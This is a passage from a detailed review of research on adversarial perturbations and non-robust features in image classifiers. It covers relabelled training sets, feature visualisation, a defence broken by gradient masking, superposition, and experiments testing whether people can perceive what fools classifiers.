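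The comparison with a backdoor is partly misleading, because somebody has to add a backdoor to the pictures, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on unaltered photographs. Whatever the networks had learned from the perturbations must also occur in those photographs.

The experiment's design also favours robust features, because the visible object matches the label in the robustified set but belongs to a random class in the non-robust set, where the useful pattern is faint. Training a network to fill in patches or remove noise rewards it for describing what is prominent in a picture, so it might miss a faint pattern no matter how informative it is.

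A further experiment by Li and colleagues partly answers this. They made non-robust sets from the networks that had learned without labels, again starting from random pictures. A new contrastive network trained on the contrastive set reached 42% on CIFAR-10, while a network trained with labels reached 22%. So contrastive learning can pick up faint patterns despite a misleading picture, and these patterns differ from the ones labelled training uses.

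Similarly, adversarial perturbations transferred well between three architectures that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained with different objectives. Some of that gap comes from how the attack is set up. A contrastive network with a classifier on top was 79% accurate without an attack. Perturbations computed from the full contrastive objective lowered its accuracy to 70%, while a simplified version, which only pushed the network's response away from its original value, lowered it to 33%. Attacking the classifier itself lowered it to less than 1%. Li and colleagues accept that the distinction between objectives is not absolute.

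Li and colleagues' results narrow the claim about non-robust features but do not overturn it. The features are useful for classifying photographs, but a network's training objective strongly affects which ones it learns. Li and colleagues write that their findings justify the human intuition that these noise-like patterns miss the essence of a picture. However, the experiments had no human participants, and people might still be able to recognise a pattern that only some networks learn.

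### Whiskers and noses

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon suggest that many non-robust features are small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. Such a part could look meaningless in a perturbation but still be good evidence for a cat or a dog. Non-robust features might instead respond to accidental regularities in the dataset that are unrelated to anything a person would use.

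To check this, they trained networks on relabelled sets and tested them on robustified pictures. If robustified pictures contain only robust features, and the networks have learned only unrelated non-robust ones, the networks should do no better than guessing. If the non-robust features are parts of the robust patterns, some should survive in the robustified pictures and help the networks classify them.

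On CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, the network with random labels scored 21% to 23% on pictures made with robust models of various budgets. Leaked robust features could explain that, so Springer and colleagues relied on the network with fixed labels as a control. It scored only 11% to 14%, but the robust features should have pushed it below 10%. On the nine ImageNet classes, where guessing scores 11%, the network with fixed labels scored 22% to 24%, although the large share of dogs probably makes the comparison with guessing less reliable.

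The results are good evidence that robust and non-robust features occur together. They are weaker evidence that one is part of the other, because Crawford and colleagues found that robustified sets still contain non-robust features. Adjusting a picture until a robust model classifies it as a dog might add whiskers, but it might also add an unrelated pattern that usually appears with dogs. The whiskers and noses are the authors' illustration, and no experiment in the paper showed that the networks had learned them.

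Springer and colleagues also found that perturbations transfer best when they are computed on slightly robust networks. They computed perturbations with a whole-image budget of 2 on one network and tested them on networks with other architectures. Perturbations from a standard network seldom produced the intended wrong class. Those from a network trained with a budget of about 1/16 did so far more often, but this advantage faded at much larger training budgets. Different networks therefore seem to share features that withstand a very small change more than they share the most fragile ones. This makes it harder to use transfer as evidence about non-robust features, because a perturbation that transfers well may do so partly through features that are robust at a smaller budget.

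### Five collections of medical images

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues applied the random-label method to tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels. The researchers averaged accuracy across classes because some diagnoses are much more common than others, and a classifier could otherwise score well by always giving the most common one.

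On all five datasets, networks trained on the relabelled images did much better than chance. They scored 59% on the tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 82% on the chest X-rays, where chance is 50%. An adversarially trained network scored 84% on the same X-rays.

Non-robust features helped standard networks on clean pictures but generally hurt them on corrupted ones. On the tissue slides, a standard network was 89% accurate and a robust one 76%. After common corruptions such as blur, noise and changes of contrast, the standard network fell to 25% and the robust one to 46%. On the corrupted retinal scans, the standard network was 28% accurate and the robust one 61%. The chest X-rays were the exception, as the robust network did not have the best results on the corrupted pictures.

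Mouton and colleagues used only random labels, so some of the accuracy could come from leaked robust features. A fixed-label version would show how much. They also state that the relabelled pictures would look unchanged but mislabelled to a radiologist or other specialist. They didn't ask any specialists, who might also have trouble judging the original label at 32 by 32 pixels.

### What a wrong-looking label cannot prove

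Ilyas and colleagues write that the relabelled pictures contain no "predictive human-visible information". Their evidence is that the pictures are nearly indistinguishable from the originals, so the new labels look wrong. But this evidence concerns the picture as a whole. A person who sees an obvious bird will reject the label "cat" whatever else the picture contains, so we can't infer from that rejection what the person would see in the perturbation alone.

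Suppose the perturbations were faint drawings of the new class, like the boat outline in the earlier example. People might not notice the outline over a photograph of a truck, so the label "boat" would look like a mistake. A training set made this way could produce the same results as the ones Ilyas and colleagues built, even though people could name the drawings if the contrast were higher.

Colour is a more realistic example. Nakkiran suggests that a perturbation from "dog" towards "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Similarly, Engstrom and colleagues write in their reply to Wallace that if a classifier associates green backgrounds with frogs and wrongly labels a horse on grass as a frog, a new network can learn the association from that mistake. The label looks absurd, but it is based on the colour of the grass, which a person could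 easily name. A broad tint would often be a robust feature, and the fixed labels should prevent it from helping, but they don't rule out faint patterns that are both non-robust and nameable.

Li and colleagues come closer to showing non-robust features by themselves. They started from random noise instead of a photograph, so no bird or truck could distract the viewer, and adjusted it to match a standard model's responses. They describe the results as noise-like, whereas the same procedure with a robust model produced recognisable objects. But that is their own judgement, and the remaining starting noise could hide a faint pattern. Ilyas and colleagues had built a training set from noise in much the same way. A new network trained on it reached 46% accuracy, compared with 88% for the version that started from photographs. Pictures made from noise may therefore leave out some of the useful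 features that a person would need to see.

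## Pictures of features: what gradients, averaged perturbations and network internals show

The visible object in a relabelled picture distracts from the perturbation, so it helps to look at pictures of the features and perturbations themselves. A feature is a function and has no appearance of its own. Every way of picturing it therefore involves choices, some of which affect whether the result looks like an object or noise.

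### Three ways to picture a feature

The simplest way to picture a feature is to plot the gradient of the feature, rather than of the loss, with respect to the pixels. Researchers typically display zero as mid-grey, positive values as lighter and negative values as darker. If the feature is a weighted sum of pixels, the picture shows the weights. In a deep network the gradient differs from one photograph to the next, so each picture describes the feature only near the photograph used to compute it.

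Researchers can also change an image until it excites the feature $f$ as strongly as possible. They start from a photograph or random noise, $x_0$, and take many steps along the gradient to find

$$\max_{\delta} f(x_0+\delta),$$

often with no limit on the size of $\delta$. The result may be far from anything that a small perturbation could produce.

Researchers can also magnify an actual perturbation. A change of up to 8 levels is too faint to study, but multiplying it by 15 and adding it to mid-grey (128) spreads it over values from 8 to 248.

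### Standard and robust models

In *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness*, the first version of their paper on robustness and accuracy, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) ran PGD with a much larger perturbation limit than they had used in training. Attacks on a robust model often produced pictures that looked like real examples of another class, while attacks on a standard model with the same limit produced pictures that looked like noisy versions of the original. Tsipras and colleagues attribute the difference to the standard model's reliance on features that predict the class only weakly.

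Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared standard and robust ResNet-50s. They used the matching procedure behind the robustified training sets, which adjusts one photograph until the network responds to it as it does to a second. As in those sets, the adjusted photograph resembled the second one when the network was robust, but usually still looked like the first when the network was standard. The robust network gave the same result for classes absent from its training data and for structured random patterns.

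They then limited how far the first photograph could change. The standard network's responses came close to the target after a small change. The robust network's responses came close only when the limit was much larger than the one used in its training. So two pictures that produce similar responses in a robust network usually look alike to a person, which is not true of a standard network.

Engstrom and colleagues also visualised single features by optimising an image to strongly activate one unit in the last layer before the decision. For the robust network, this produced recognisable patterns, and each unit gave the same kind of pattern from different starting images. The patterns also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most, which suggests they were not artefacts of the optimisation. For the standard network, most of the resulting images looked meaningless or barely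 differed from the starting image.

These results are good evidence about what robust networks respond to, but the noise from standard networks is harder to interpret. The features standard networks use may contain nothing a person could recognise, or the gradient may show them poorly.

### Why a gradient can look like noise

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that makes the second explanation plausible. A simple classifier receives two pixels that always have the same value. The total is twice that value whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and −8, so both versions of the classifier give the same output for every picture.

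Their gradients look different, however. The first is an even patch and the second is a bright pixel next to a dark one. Repeated over thousands of pixels, the second would look like noise. The second version is also more fragile, because an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 can shift its total by 1.8, compared with 0.2 for the first. Yet on real pictures both versions measure the brightness of a patch, which anyone could name. A noisy gradient is therefore weak evidence that a classifier measures something people wouldn't recognise.

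Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, explain why adversarial training favours the even weights. For a small per-pixel budget $\epsilon$, the loss under the worst perturbation is approximately

$$L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1,$$

where $\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Lowering the first term places the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes, between the classes. Helland and VanHoudnos call this *orientation*. Lowering the second term makes the loss change more gradually as the picture changes, which they call *smoothness*. In the two-pixel example, the absolute weights add up to 18 for the uneven version and only 2 for the even one.

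They argue that orientation and smoothness together are enough to make perturbations recognisable. Orientation makes the gradient point towards pictures of the other class, and smoothness lets an attack that follows the gradient reach them without getting stuck at a noisy image.

To test this, they trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 in several ways, then used each network to alter random noise in 2,048 steps towards each class, with no limit on the total change. The standard network's pictures mostly stayed close to the noise. Two networks trained with a penalty on steep changes, but without attacks, produced parts such as tyres, antler-like shapes and a ship's mast. Networks trained on attacked pictures gave the clearest pictures, including a dog, a deer and a truck.

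One network had such a heavy smoothness penalty that it classified every image as a ship. No attack could change its answer, but the pictures of its features showed nothing recognisable, so smoothness without orientation isn't enough to make such pictures recognisable. More robust networks also didn't always give more recognisable pictures. The most robust of the useful networks was trained with TRADES, a version of adversarial training with a separate smoothness penalty, and its pictures were less recognisable than those from ordinary adversarial training.

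Helland and VanHoudnos judged the pictures by eye, knowing which class each one was supposed to show, and they acknowledge that some of the standard network's pictures were identifiable only to someone who knew the target. They also mention that pictures optimised towards "horse" often included a rider. A rider isn't part of a horse, but it is recognisable evidence for the label, since about 20% of the horses in the training set have one.

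### Recognisable perturbations without robustness

If robust models give recognisable pictures, a model with recognisable pictures might also be robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, call this the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis and built a classifier to support it. The classifier receives each CIFAR picture at four resolutions (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide), with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. It also combines predictions from several of its layers using a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop one badly fooled layer from determining the final prediction.

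Attacks on this classifier produced recognisable images of the target class. Its best version, trained without adversarial examples, kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, under AutoAttack with a budget of 8 levels. These accuracies were comparable to or higher than those of the best adversarially trained models.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that most of this robustness came from *gradient masking*, in which the gradient fails to point towards nearby perturbations that would fool the classifier. The classifier's randomness made the loss change abruptly between neighbouring images, and CrossMax hid directions useful to an attacker. They therefore replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed perturbations on this easier version, and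 tried them on the full classifier. The table shows accuracy with a budget of 8 levels. Each of the last three rows adds to the one above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
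| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These are the corrected figures, as a bug in the first version of this evaluation allowed perturbations larger than the budget. They come from 100 test pictures and from models trained with the public code, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their larger models. Even so, a fall from 62% to 11% is strong evidence against the hypothesis.

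The failed defence is also relevant to whether people can recognise non-robust features. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues magnified the perturbations that had fooled the classifier and found that some were clearly interpretable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, while others were not. All of them were within the usual budget of 8 levels, so some small perturbations both changed the classifier's answer and looked recognisable when magnified. This is again a judgement by eye, but the researchers who made it were trying to refute the link between recognisability and robustness.

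Fort and Lakshminarayanan also showed how much a picture depends on the way the attack searches for it. They wrote the perturbation as a sum of patterns at several resolutions and optimised them together. In a 32 by 32 pixel picture, changing one cell of a 4 by 4 grid changes 64 pixels, so broad patterns grow quickly. With this method, attacks on even ordinary pretrained classifiers and CLIP produced recognisable images. Because the changes were large, these images show that the networks respond to recognisable patterns, but not that small perturbations exploit those patterns.

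### Picturing non-robust features one at a time

An attack on a whole network may alter many features at once. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe tried to separate these features using a mathematical approximation that holds for extremely wide networks trained in very small steps. Such a network classifies a new picture $x$ by its similarity to each training picture. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta$ measures this similarity and depends only on the network's architecture.

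The similarities between all pairs of training pictures form a table. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ are patterns of weights over the training pictures, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how much of the table its pattern accounts for. The network's output is then a sum of features, one for each pattern:

$$f^{(i)}(x) = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,\Theta(x,\mathcal{X})^\top v_i\,\big(v_i^\top Y\big).$$

$\mathcal{X}$ stands for the training pictures and $Y$ for their labels. The bracket measures how well the pattern fits the labels, and $\Theta(x,\mathcal{X})^\top v_i$ measures how well the new picture fits the pattern.

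Tsilivis and Kempe plotted the gradient of each feature for cars and planes from CIFAR-10. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. They looked much the same across seven architectures, and some had an obvious meaning. The fourth seemed to capture the picture's main colour, and the fifth its horizontal edges. Many of the first 100 features were useful but not robust, and these "seem random to human observers". The network learns the features with large eigenvalues first, which would explain why its gradient looks coherent early in training and noisy later.

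Tsilivis and Kempe made the most direct attempt to picture features that are non-robust by a formal definition, and their results support the view that people can't recognise such features. Perturbations computed from the kernel also fooled real networks, at least very wide ones trained under matching conditions. But they tested simple networks and did not run an experiment with human observers. As in the two-pixel example, a feature whose gradient looks random could still measure something simple in real photographs.

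Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, came to the opposite conclusion. They worked with the channels of a network's last convolutional layer, where a channel is the map of responses that one filter produces. They added random noise to each channel and adjusted its strength $\sigma_k$ to lower

$$L_{\text{class}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_k\left[\frac{s_k^2}{\sigma_k^2} + \log\frac{\sigma_k^2}{s_k^2} - 1\right].$$

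The first term is low when the network gives the right answer despite the noise. The bracket is zero when the noise is as strong as the channel's natural variation, $s_k$, and grows with the difference between them. $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Channels whose final noise level was above a threshold counted as robust, and the rest as non-robust.

Kim, Lee and Ro then optimised images to activate each group of channels. For attacked pictures, the images for the non-robust group resembled the class the network had wrongly predicted. With only those channels switched on, a VGG-16 made the same wrong prediction for 93% of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and 66% on Tiny ImageNet. They conclude that people can perceive meaning in non-robust features.

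There are several reasons for doubt. The main experiments used adversarially trained networks, whose features are more recognisable to begin with. The method for making the images penalised high frequencies, which favours natural-looking results. The evidence that people can recognise what the images show is the researchers' own judgement. "Non-robust" also has a different meaning here. It describes a channel that tolerates little added noise, which an attacker can't necessarily reverse within the budget.

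Another problem is that the selection of channels used the correct label. The robust channels alone classified 99.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while the whole VGG-16 classified only 79.7% correctly. Channels can't contain more information about the class than the network they belong to, so the selection itself probably conveyed the correct label.

### Averaging 2,700 perturbations

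Menn and colleagues proposed that perturbations contain recognisable patterns that are hard to see because each network adds its own noise and has learned only part of the pattern. Averaging the perturbations from many networks should cancel the noise and combine the parts.

They took 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes such as shark, teapot and pizza. For every photograph they made ten copies with slightly different random noise for each of 270 networks. They then attacked each network on its own copies. The main attack was an early form of PGD with 50 steps and a budget of about 5 levels, aimed at any wrong answer. This gave 2,700 perturbations per photograph, which they averaged:

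$$V(x) = \frac{1}{270 \times 10}\sum_{i=1}^{270}\sum_{j=1}^{10} V_i(x + n_{ij}),$$

where $V_i$ is the perturbation computed on network $i$ and $n_{ij}$ is the random noise in copy $j$.

Suppose all the networks' perturbations share a pattern with a strength of 1 level, and each also has a part specific to its network, with a typical strength of 4 levels. If the network-specific parts are independent, averaging over 270 networks shrinks them to $4/\sqrt{270}$, or about 0.24 levels. The shared pattern stays at 1 level, so it goes from a quarter as strong as the network-specific part to about four times as strong.

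To display the average, Menn and colleagues reversed its sign and rescaled its brightness and contrast to match ordinary photographs. The averaged perturbations then showed shapes like those in the original photographs, such as the outline of the shark, while perturbations from a single network looked like noise. They had to reverse the sign because the attack had added a faint negative of the shark, which lowers the contrast of the features that identify it. They call this the *masking effect*.

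They tested this on people, unlike most researchers who make such pictures. Twelve participants looked at each set of 50 averaged perturbations and chose one of 20 classes for each picture. After the researchers dropped the highest and lowest scores in each set, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

People were not shown the single-network perturbations, but a VGG-16 that was not used to make the averaged perturbations classified both kinds. It was 56% accurate on the averaged perturbations and 5.5% accurate on the single-network ones. With two other attack methods, it was 38% accurate on the averaged perturbations and about 5% accurate on the single-network ones.

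Menn and colleagues also ruled out some ways the procedure could have created the shapes. The shapes remained, though less distinct, when no noise was added to the copies. They also appeared with two attacks that search by trial and error instead of using gradients. The researchers let perturbed values go outside the normal brightness range, because cutting them off would have copied some of the photograph's bright and dark areas into the perturbation.

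### What averaging keeps

Averaging can reveal a pattern hidden in every perturbation, but it also discards what the networks don't share. To find out whether the shared part matters, Menn and colleagues set every value of each perturbation to +5 or −5 levels, according to its sign, and tested the result on four networks that had not contributed to the averages. The table compares averaged perturbations with those computed on one of the four, a ResNet-50.

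| Accuracy | ResNet-50 | Other three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 83% | 79% to 84% |
| Random noise of the same size | 82% | 80% to 84% |
| Perturbation from the ResNet-50 | 0% | 59% to 68% |
| Averaged perturbation | 13% | 11% to 17% |

The averaged perturbation fooled all four networks, so the shared part is clearly important. But the ResNet-50's own perturbation was more effective against the ResNet-50, and part of that effect presumably came from the pattern specific to that network, which averaging removes.

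The recognisable shape may also not be what fools the networks. Keeping only the sign of each value in the perturbation makes the faintest values as strong as the strongest, so the result differs from the picture that participants saw. In another test, the researchers kept only the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline, and accuracy fell from 82% to between 32% and 37%. When they kept only the background, it fell to between 61% and 69%. Changes to the object therefore reduced accuracy more than changes to the background, but they may include fine, unrecognisable patterns as well as the visible shape.

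The participants recognised the object already in the photograph. Their success shows that attacks weaken evidence people can name, but not that a perturbation contains recognisable evidence for the *wrong* class, which is the subject of the experiments with relabelled training sets.

Attacks aimed at a chosen class are more relevant to that question. When Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations that pushed a Siamese cat towards "tiger", the fur and blue eyes turned orange and the stripes became stronger. A hen pushed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. But they chose pairs of similar classes, magnified the changes before adding them to the photograph, and described the results themselves. For very different classes, such as a car and a snake, they note that the networks make the change in different ways and the patterns tend to cancel out.

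Looking at a perturbation without its photograph may also hide what it does. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) gave a VGG-19 a photograph, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and compared the scores for all 1,000 classes. When the perturbation was *universal*, meaning that it works on most photographs, the scores for the sum closely followed those for the perturbation alone. When the perturbation was made for one photograph, the two sets of scores had little relation. They conclude that a perturbation made for one photograph forms features only in combination with that photograph. If so, the target class might be unrecognisable in the magnified perturbation even if the combination contained something a person could name.

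### Superposition, or many unrelated features at once

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers another reason why perturbations might look like noise. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions in its internal responses can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also activates others slightly. This rarely causes trouble on ordinary pictures, where only a few features are active and the network can filter out weak responses.

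Suppose a "cat ear" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features, such as wheels, leaves and letters, and the network ignores any response below 0.3. An ordinary picture with two of the unrelated features fully active gives the ear feature a false response of 0.2, which the network ignores. An attacker who can change each feature by only 0.1 can't trigger the ear feature by raising it alone, because a response of 0.1 is also ignored. But raising the 50 other features produces a false response of $50 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, and the network detects an ear. A picture of this perturbation would be a faint mixture of wheels, leaves and letters with no ear in it. Each feature might be recognisable separately, but the mixture would probably look like noise.

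Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks like the one Elimadi later used, which compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a negative $b$ removes weak false responses. Networks store more features when few are active at a time, so the researchers controlled the amount of superposition by varying how many features were active. They trained 30 networks and attacked each one with perturbations 10% as long as the average input. Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

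Nobody knows the full list of features in a real classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They took ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with different adversarial budgets and trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that reconstructs the classifier's internal responses using only a few active units from a long list, on each one. The reconstruction error should be higher when more features overlap. For the same number of active units, the error was lower for the more robust classifiers, which fits the theory.

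They also counted the active units for ordinary and attacked pictures. The table gives the averages at five points in the network.

| Point in the network | Ordinary pictures | Single-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

PGD nearly tripled the number of active units in the last stage, as expected if it exploits many features at once. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also found that attacks have most of their effect late in a network. In a ResNet-152, attacks on the final output hardly affected simple classifiers applied to the earlier layers, and the probability of the target class rose only in the last few layers.

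The evidence from real networks is still indirect. A robust classifier's responses might be easier to rebuild because they are simpler overall, whether or not its features overlap less. Any unfamiliar picture might activate more units, and Gorton and Lewis report no comparison with random noise of the same size. They acknowledge that they could not change the amount of superposition in a real classifier to see whether its robustness changed.

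The results from the relabelled training sets are also hard to explain with the simplest version of the theory. If a perturbation towards "cat" were only a mixture of wheels and leaves, a new network trained on it should learn to associate wheels and leaves with cats, which would not help it recognise real cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain combinations of features that are useful, but they did not test this. The results would be easier to reconcile with Springer and colleagues' idea that perturbations contain small parts of the class itself, such as whiskers.

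If perturbations are mixtures of features, people might recognise the features once they are separated. A sparse autoencoder could help identify which features an attack activates, and researchers could then visualise each one and ask people what it shows. Gorton and Lewis counted the active features but did not visualise them.

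## Experiments on people: can they perceive what fools a classifier?

Menn and colleagues tested averaged perturbations on people, and other researchers have also shown adversarial images to participants. In most of the other experiments, participants choose from a few given answers. Their choices show whether a pattern influences people, but are weaker evidence that anyone can recognise it.

### Photographs shown for a sixteenth of a second

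Perturbations often transfer from one network to another, and Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether they also transfer to people. They computed each perturbation on ten CNNs at once, because a perturbation that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They added a layer to the front of some networks to blur the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. They wanted changes that people would notice on the screen but that wouldn't alter the answer of someone with plenty of time.

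The 38 participants sorted photographs into two classes: cats or dogs, spiders or snakes, or broccoli or cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of changing visual noise. People make mistakes at this speed even with unaltered photographs, so even a weak effect of altering a photograph can show up in their answers.

A perturbation could cause mistakes just by spoiling the picture. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues added the same perturbation upside down, which hardly affected the two networks they had kept for testing. Most participants made more mistakes with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later included the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine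 perception* (2023), and estimated that the upright perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points.

The flipped perturbation isn't a perfect control, because the upright one may cover an important part of the animal that the flipped one misses. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time with the cat and dog images, the error rate was still 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. The researchers accept that hidden details may explain some of the original effect.

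Another test by Elsayed and colleagues avoids this problem. They took a photograph that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane, and perturbed it towards "dog" by up to 40 levels. Participants still had to answer "cat" or "dog". Both answers are wrong, so merely hiding part of the aeroplane shouldn't favour "dog". For all three pairs of classes, participants chose the target class significantly more than half the time. The bias was clear in their quick answers but not in their slow ones.

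These perturbations were detectable by design, and they influenced people who saw the picture only briefly. The button presses don't show whether anyone saw a dog in the aeroplane. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations often disrupted or strengthened edges and altered textures. An extra edge might change a hurried guess without looking like part of a dog. A feature that takes a change of 32 levels to reverse may be robust to a change of 8, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about features that are non-robust at the usual perturbation sizes.

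### Guessing what the machine saw

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess the label a network had given an image. They recruited 1,800 participants online for eight experiments, and each image stayed on the screen until the participant answered. Four experiments used *fooling images*, which are patterns that a network confidently classifies as an object, such as a round golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel". Others used images like television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with adversarial surface textures. Most of the experiments therefore didn't use perturbed photographs.

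Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that this number can be high even when participants agree with the network on few images. In two of the experiments, participants chose from 48 labels for each of 48 images, so guessing would give one match on average. Anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the network, and so did half of those with exactly one. By this method, 45% of participants guessing at random would count as agreeing.

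Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead. The table gives both measures.

| Images and choice | Participants | Share above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the network's answer | 161 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
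| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static, pick one of eight images to fit a label | 167 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine other digits | 164 | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 195 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with an adversarial texture, two labels | 368 | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Agreement of 10% is almost five times chance, so people's answers have something in common with the network's. But none of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on even half of the images. Agreement also varied greatly between images. One fooling image looks like a chain-link fence, and people labelled it as one, but on 21 of the 48 images agreement was at or below chance.

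Some of the remaining agreement depended on which labels people could choose from. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the fooling images and asked 100 people to choose from four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. For another 100 people, the wrong labels also suited the image. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement in this group fell to 28.5%, which suggests that the images helped people rule out unrelated labels but gave them little help in choosing among plausible ones.

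This is a harsh test because the researchers chose the alternatives for their resemblance to the image, so the result doesn't show that the image looks nothing like a volcano. But a person who recognised a volcano would easily reject the table lamp, and the network was more than 99% confident in its label with all 1,000 labels available.

The results also depended on which images were used. For ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues asked people which of five fooling images looked most like the class and which looked least like it. New participants agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. Even when the images fooled at least nine of ten networks, people agreed with the networks above chance only if the alternative labels were random. Agreement was slightly below chance when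 the alternatives suited the image.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on non-robust features. They started from random noise and changed it with a gradient attack until a standard network was more than 99% confident that it showed a particular class. The 200 participants saw three of these images and five photographs of a class, and had to pick which of the three showed that class. Participants did no better than the one in three expected from guessing, and did not score significantly above chance on any single image.

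This supports Li and colleagues' later judgement by eye that such pictures look like noise. But the attack stopped once the network's confidence was high, so leftover noise could have hidden a faint pattern, as it could have in Li and colleagues' pictures.

Zhou and Firestone didn't test perturbations that make tiny changes all over a photograph, such as the well-known one that makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon. They doubted that people could see the gibbon, even with only two labels to choose from. They suggest that the limits of eyesight and screens may be why, since some of these changes are smaller than one intensity level and a monitor can't display them. Dujmović and colleagues answer that eyesight can't be the main explanation for their own results, because the same algorithm produced some images that people could match to the label and others that they couldn't.

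Zhou and Firestone also doubted that their participants had recognised most of the images. They compared the task to seeing a dog in a cloud. People can see the likeness without thinking the cloud is a dog, whereas a classifier has to give its best label whether an image shows a dog or only looks like one.

The formal definition of a non-robust feature doesn't mention people. However, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), a philosophical discussion of these experiments and of Ilyas and colleagues' work, states that "non-robust" means "incomprehensible to humans" in machine learning. Under that definition, no experiment could find a recognisable non-robust feature.

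### Small changes without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller perturbations, which changed each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. They computed the perturbations using six accurate ImageNet networks together, and made sure they still worked when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted. Online participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they wanted, then answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?"

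Since both versions show the same object, that object can't determine the answer. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments, which differed in the pair of images:

- Both images showed a cat. One perturbation made the networks more confident that it was a cat, and the other made them less confident.
- Both images showed something else. One had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation reversed left to right.
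- Both images again showed something else, such as an omelette. One had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other a perturbation towards a different class, such as "truck".

Averaged over the four budgets, people picked the image the networks favoured 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment, and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. The effect grew with the budget.

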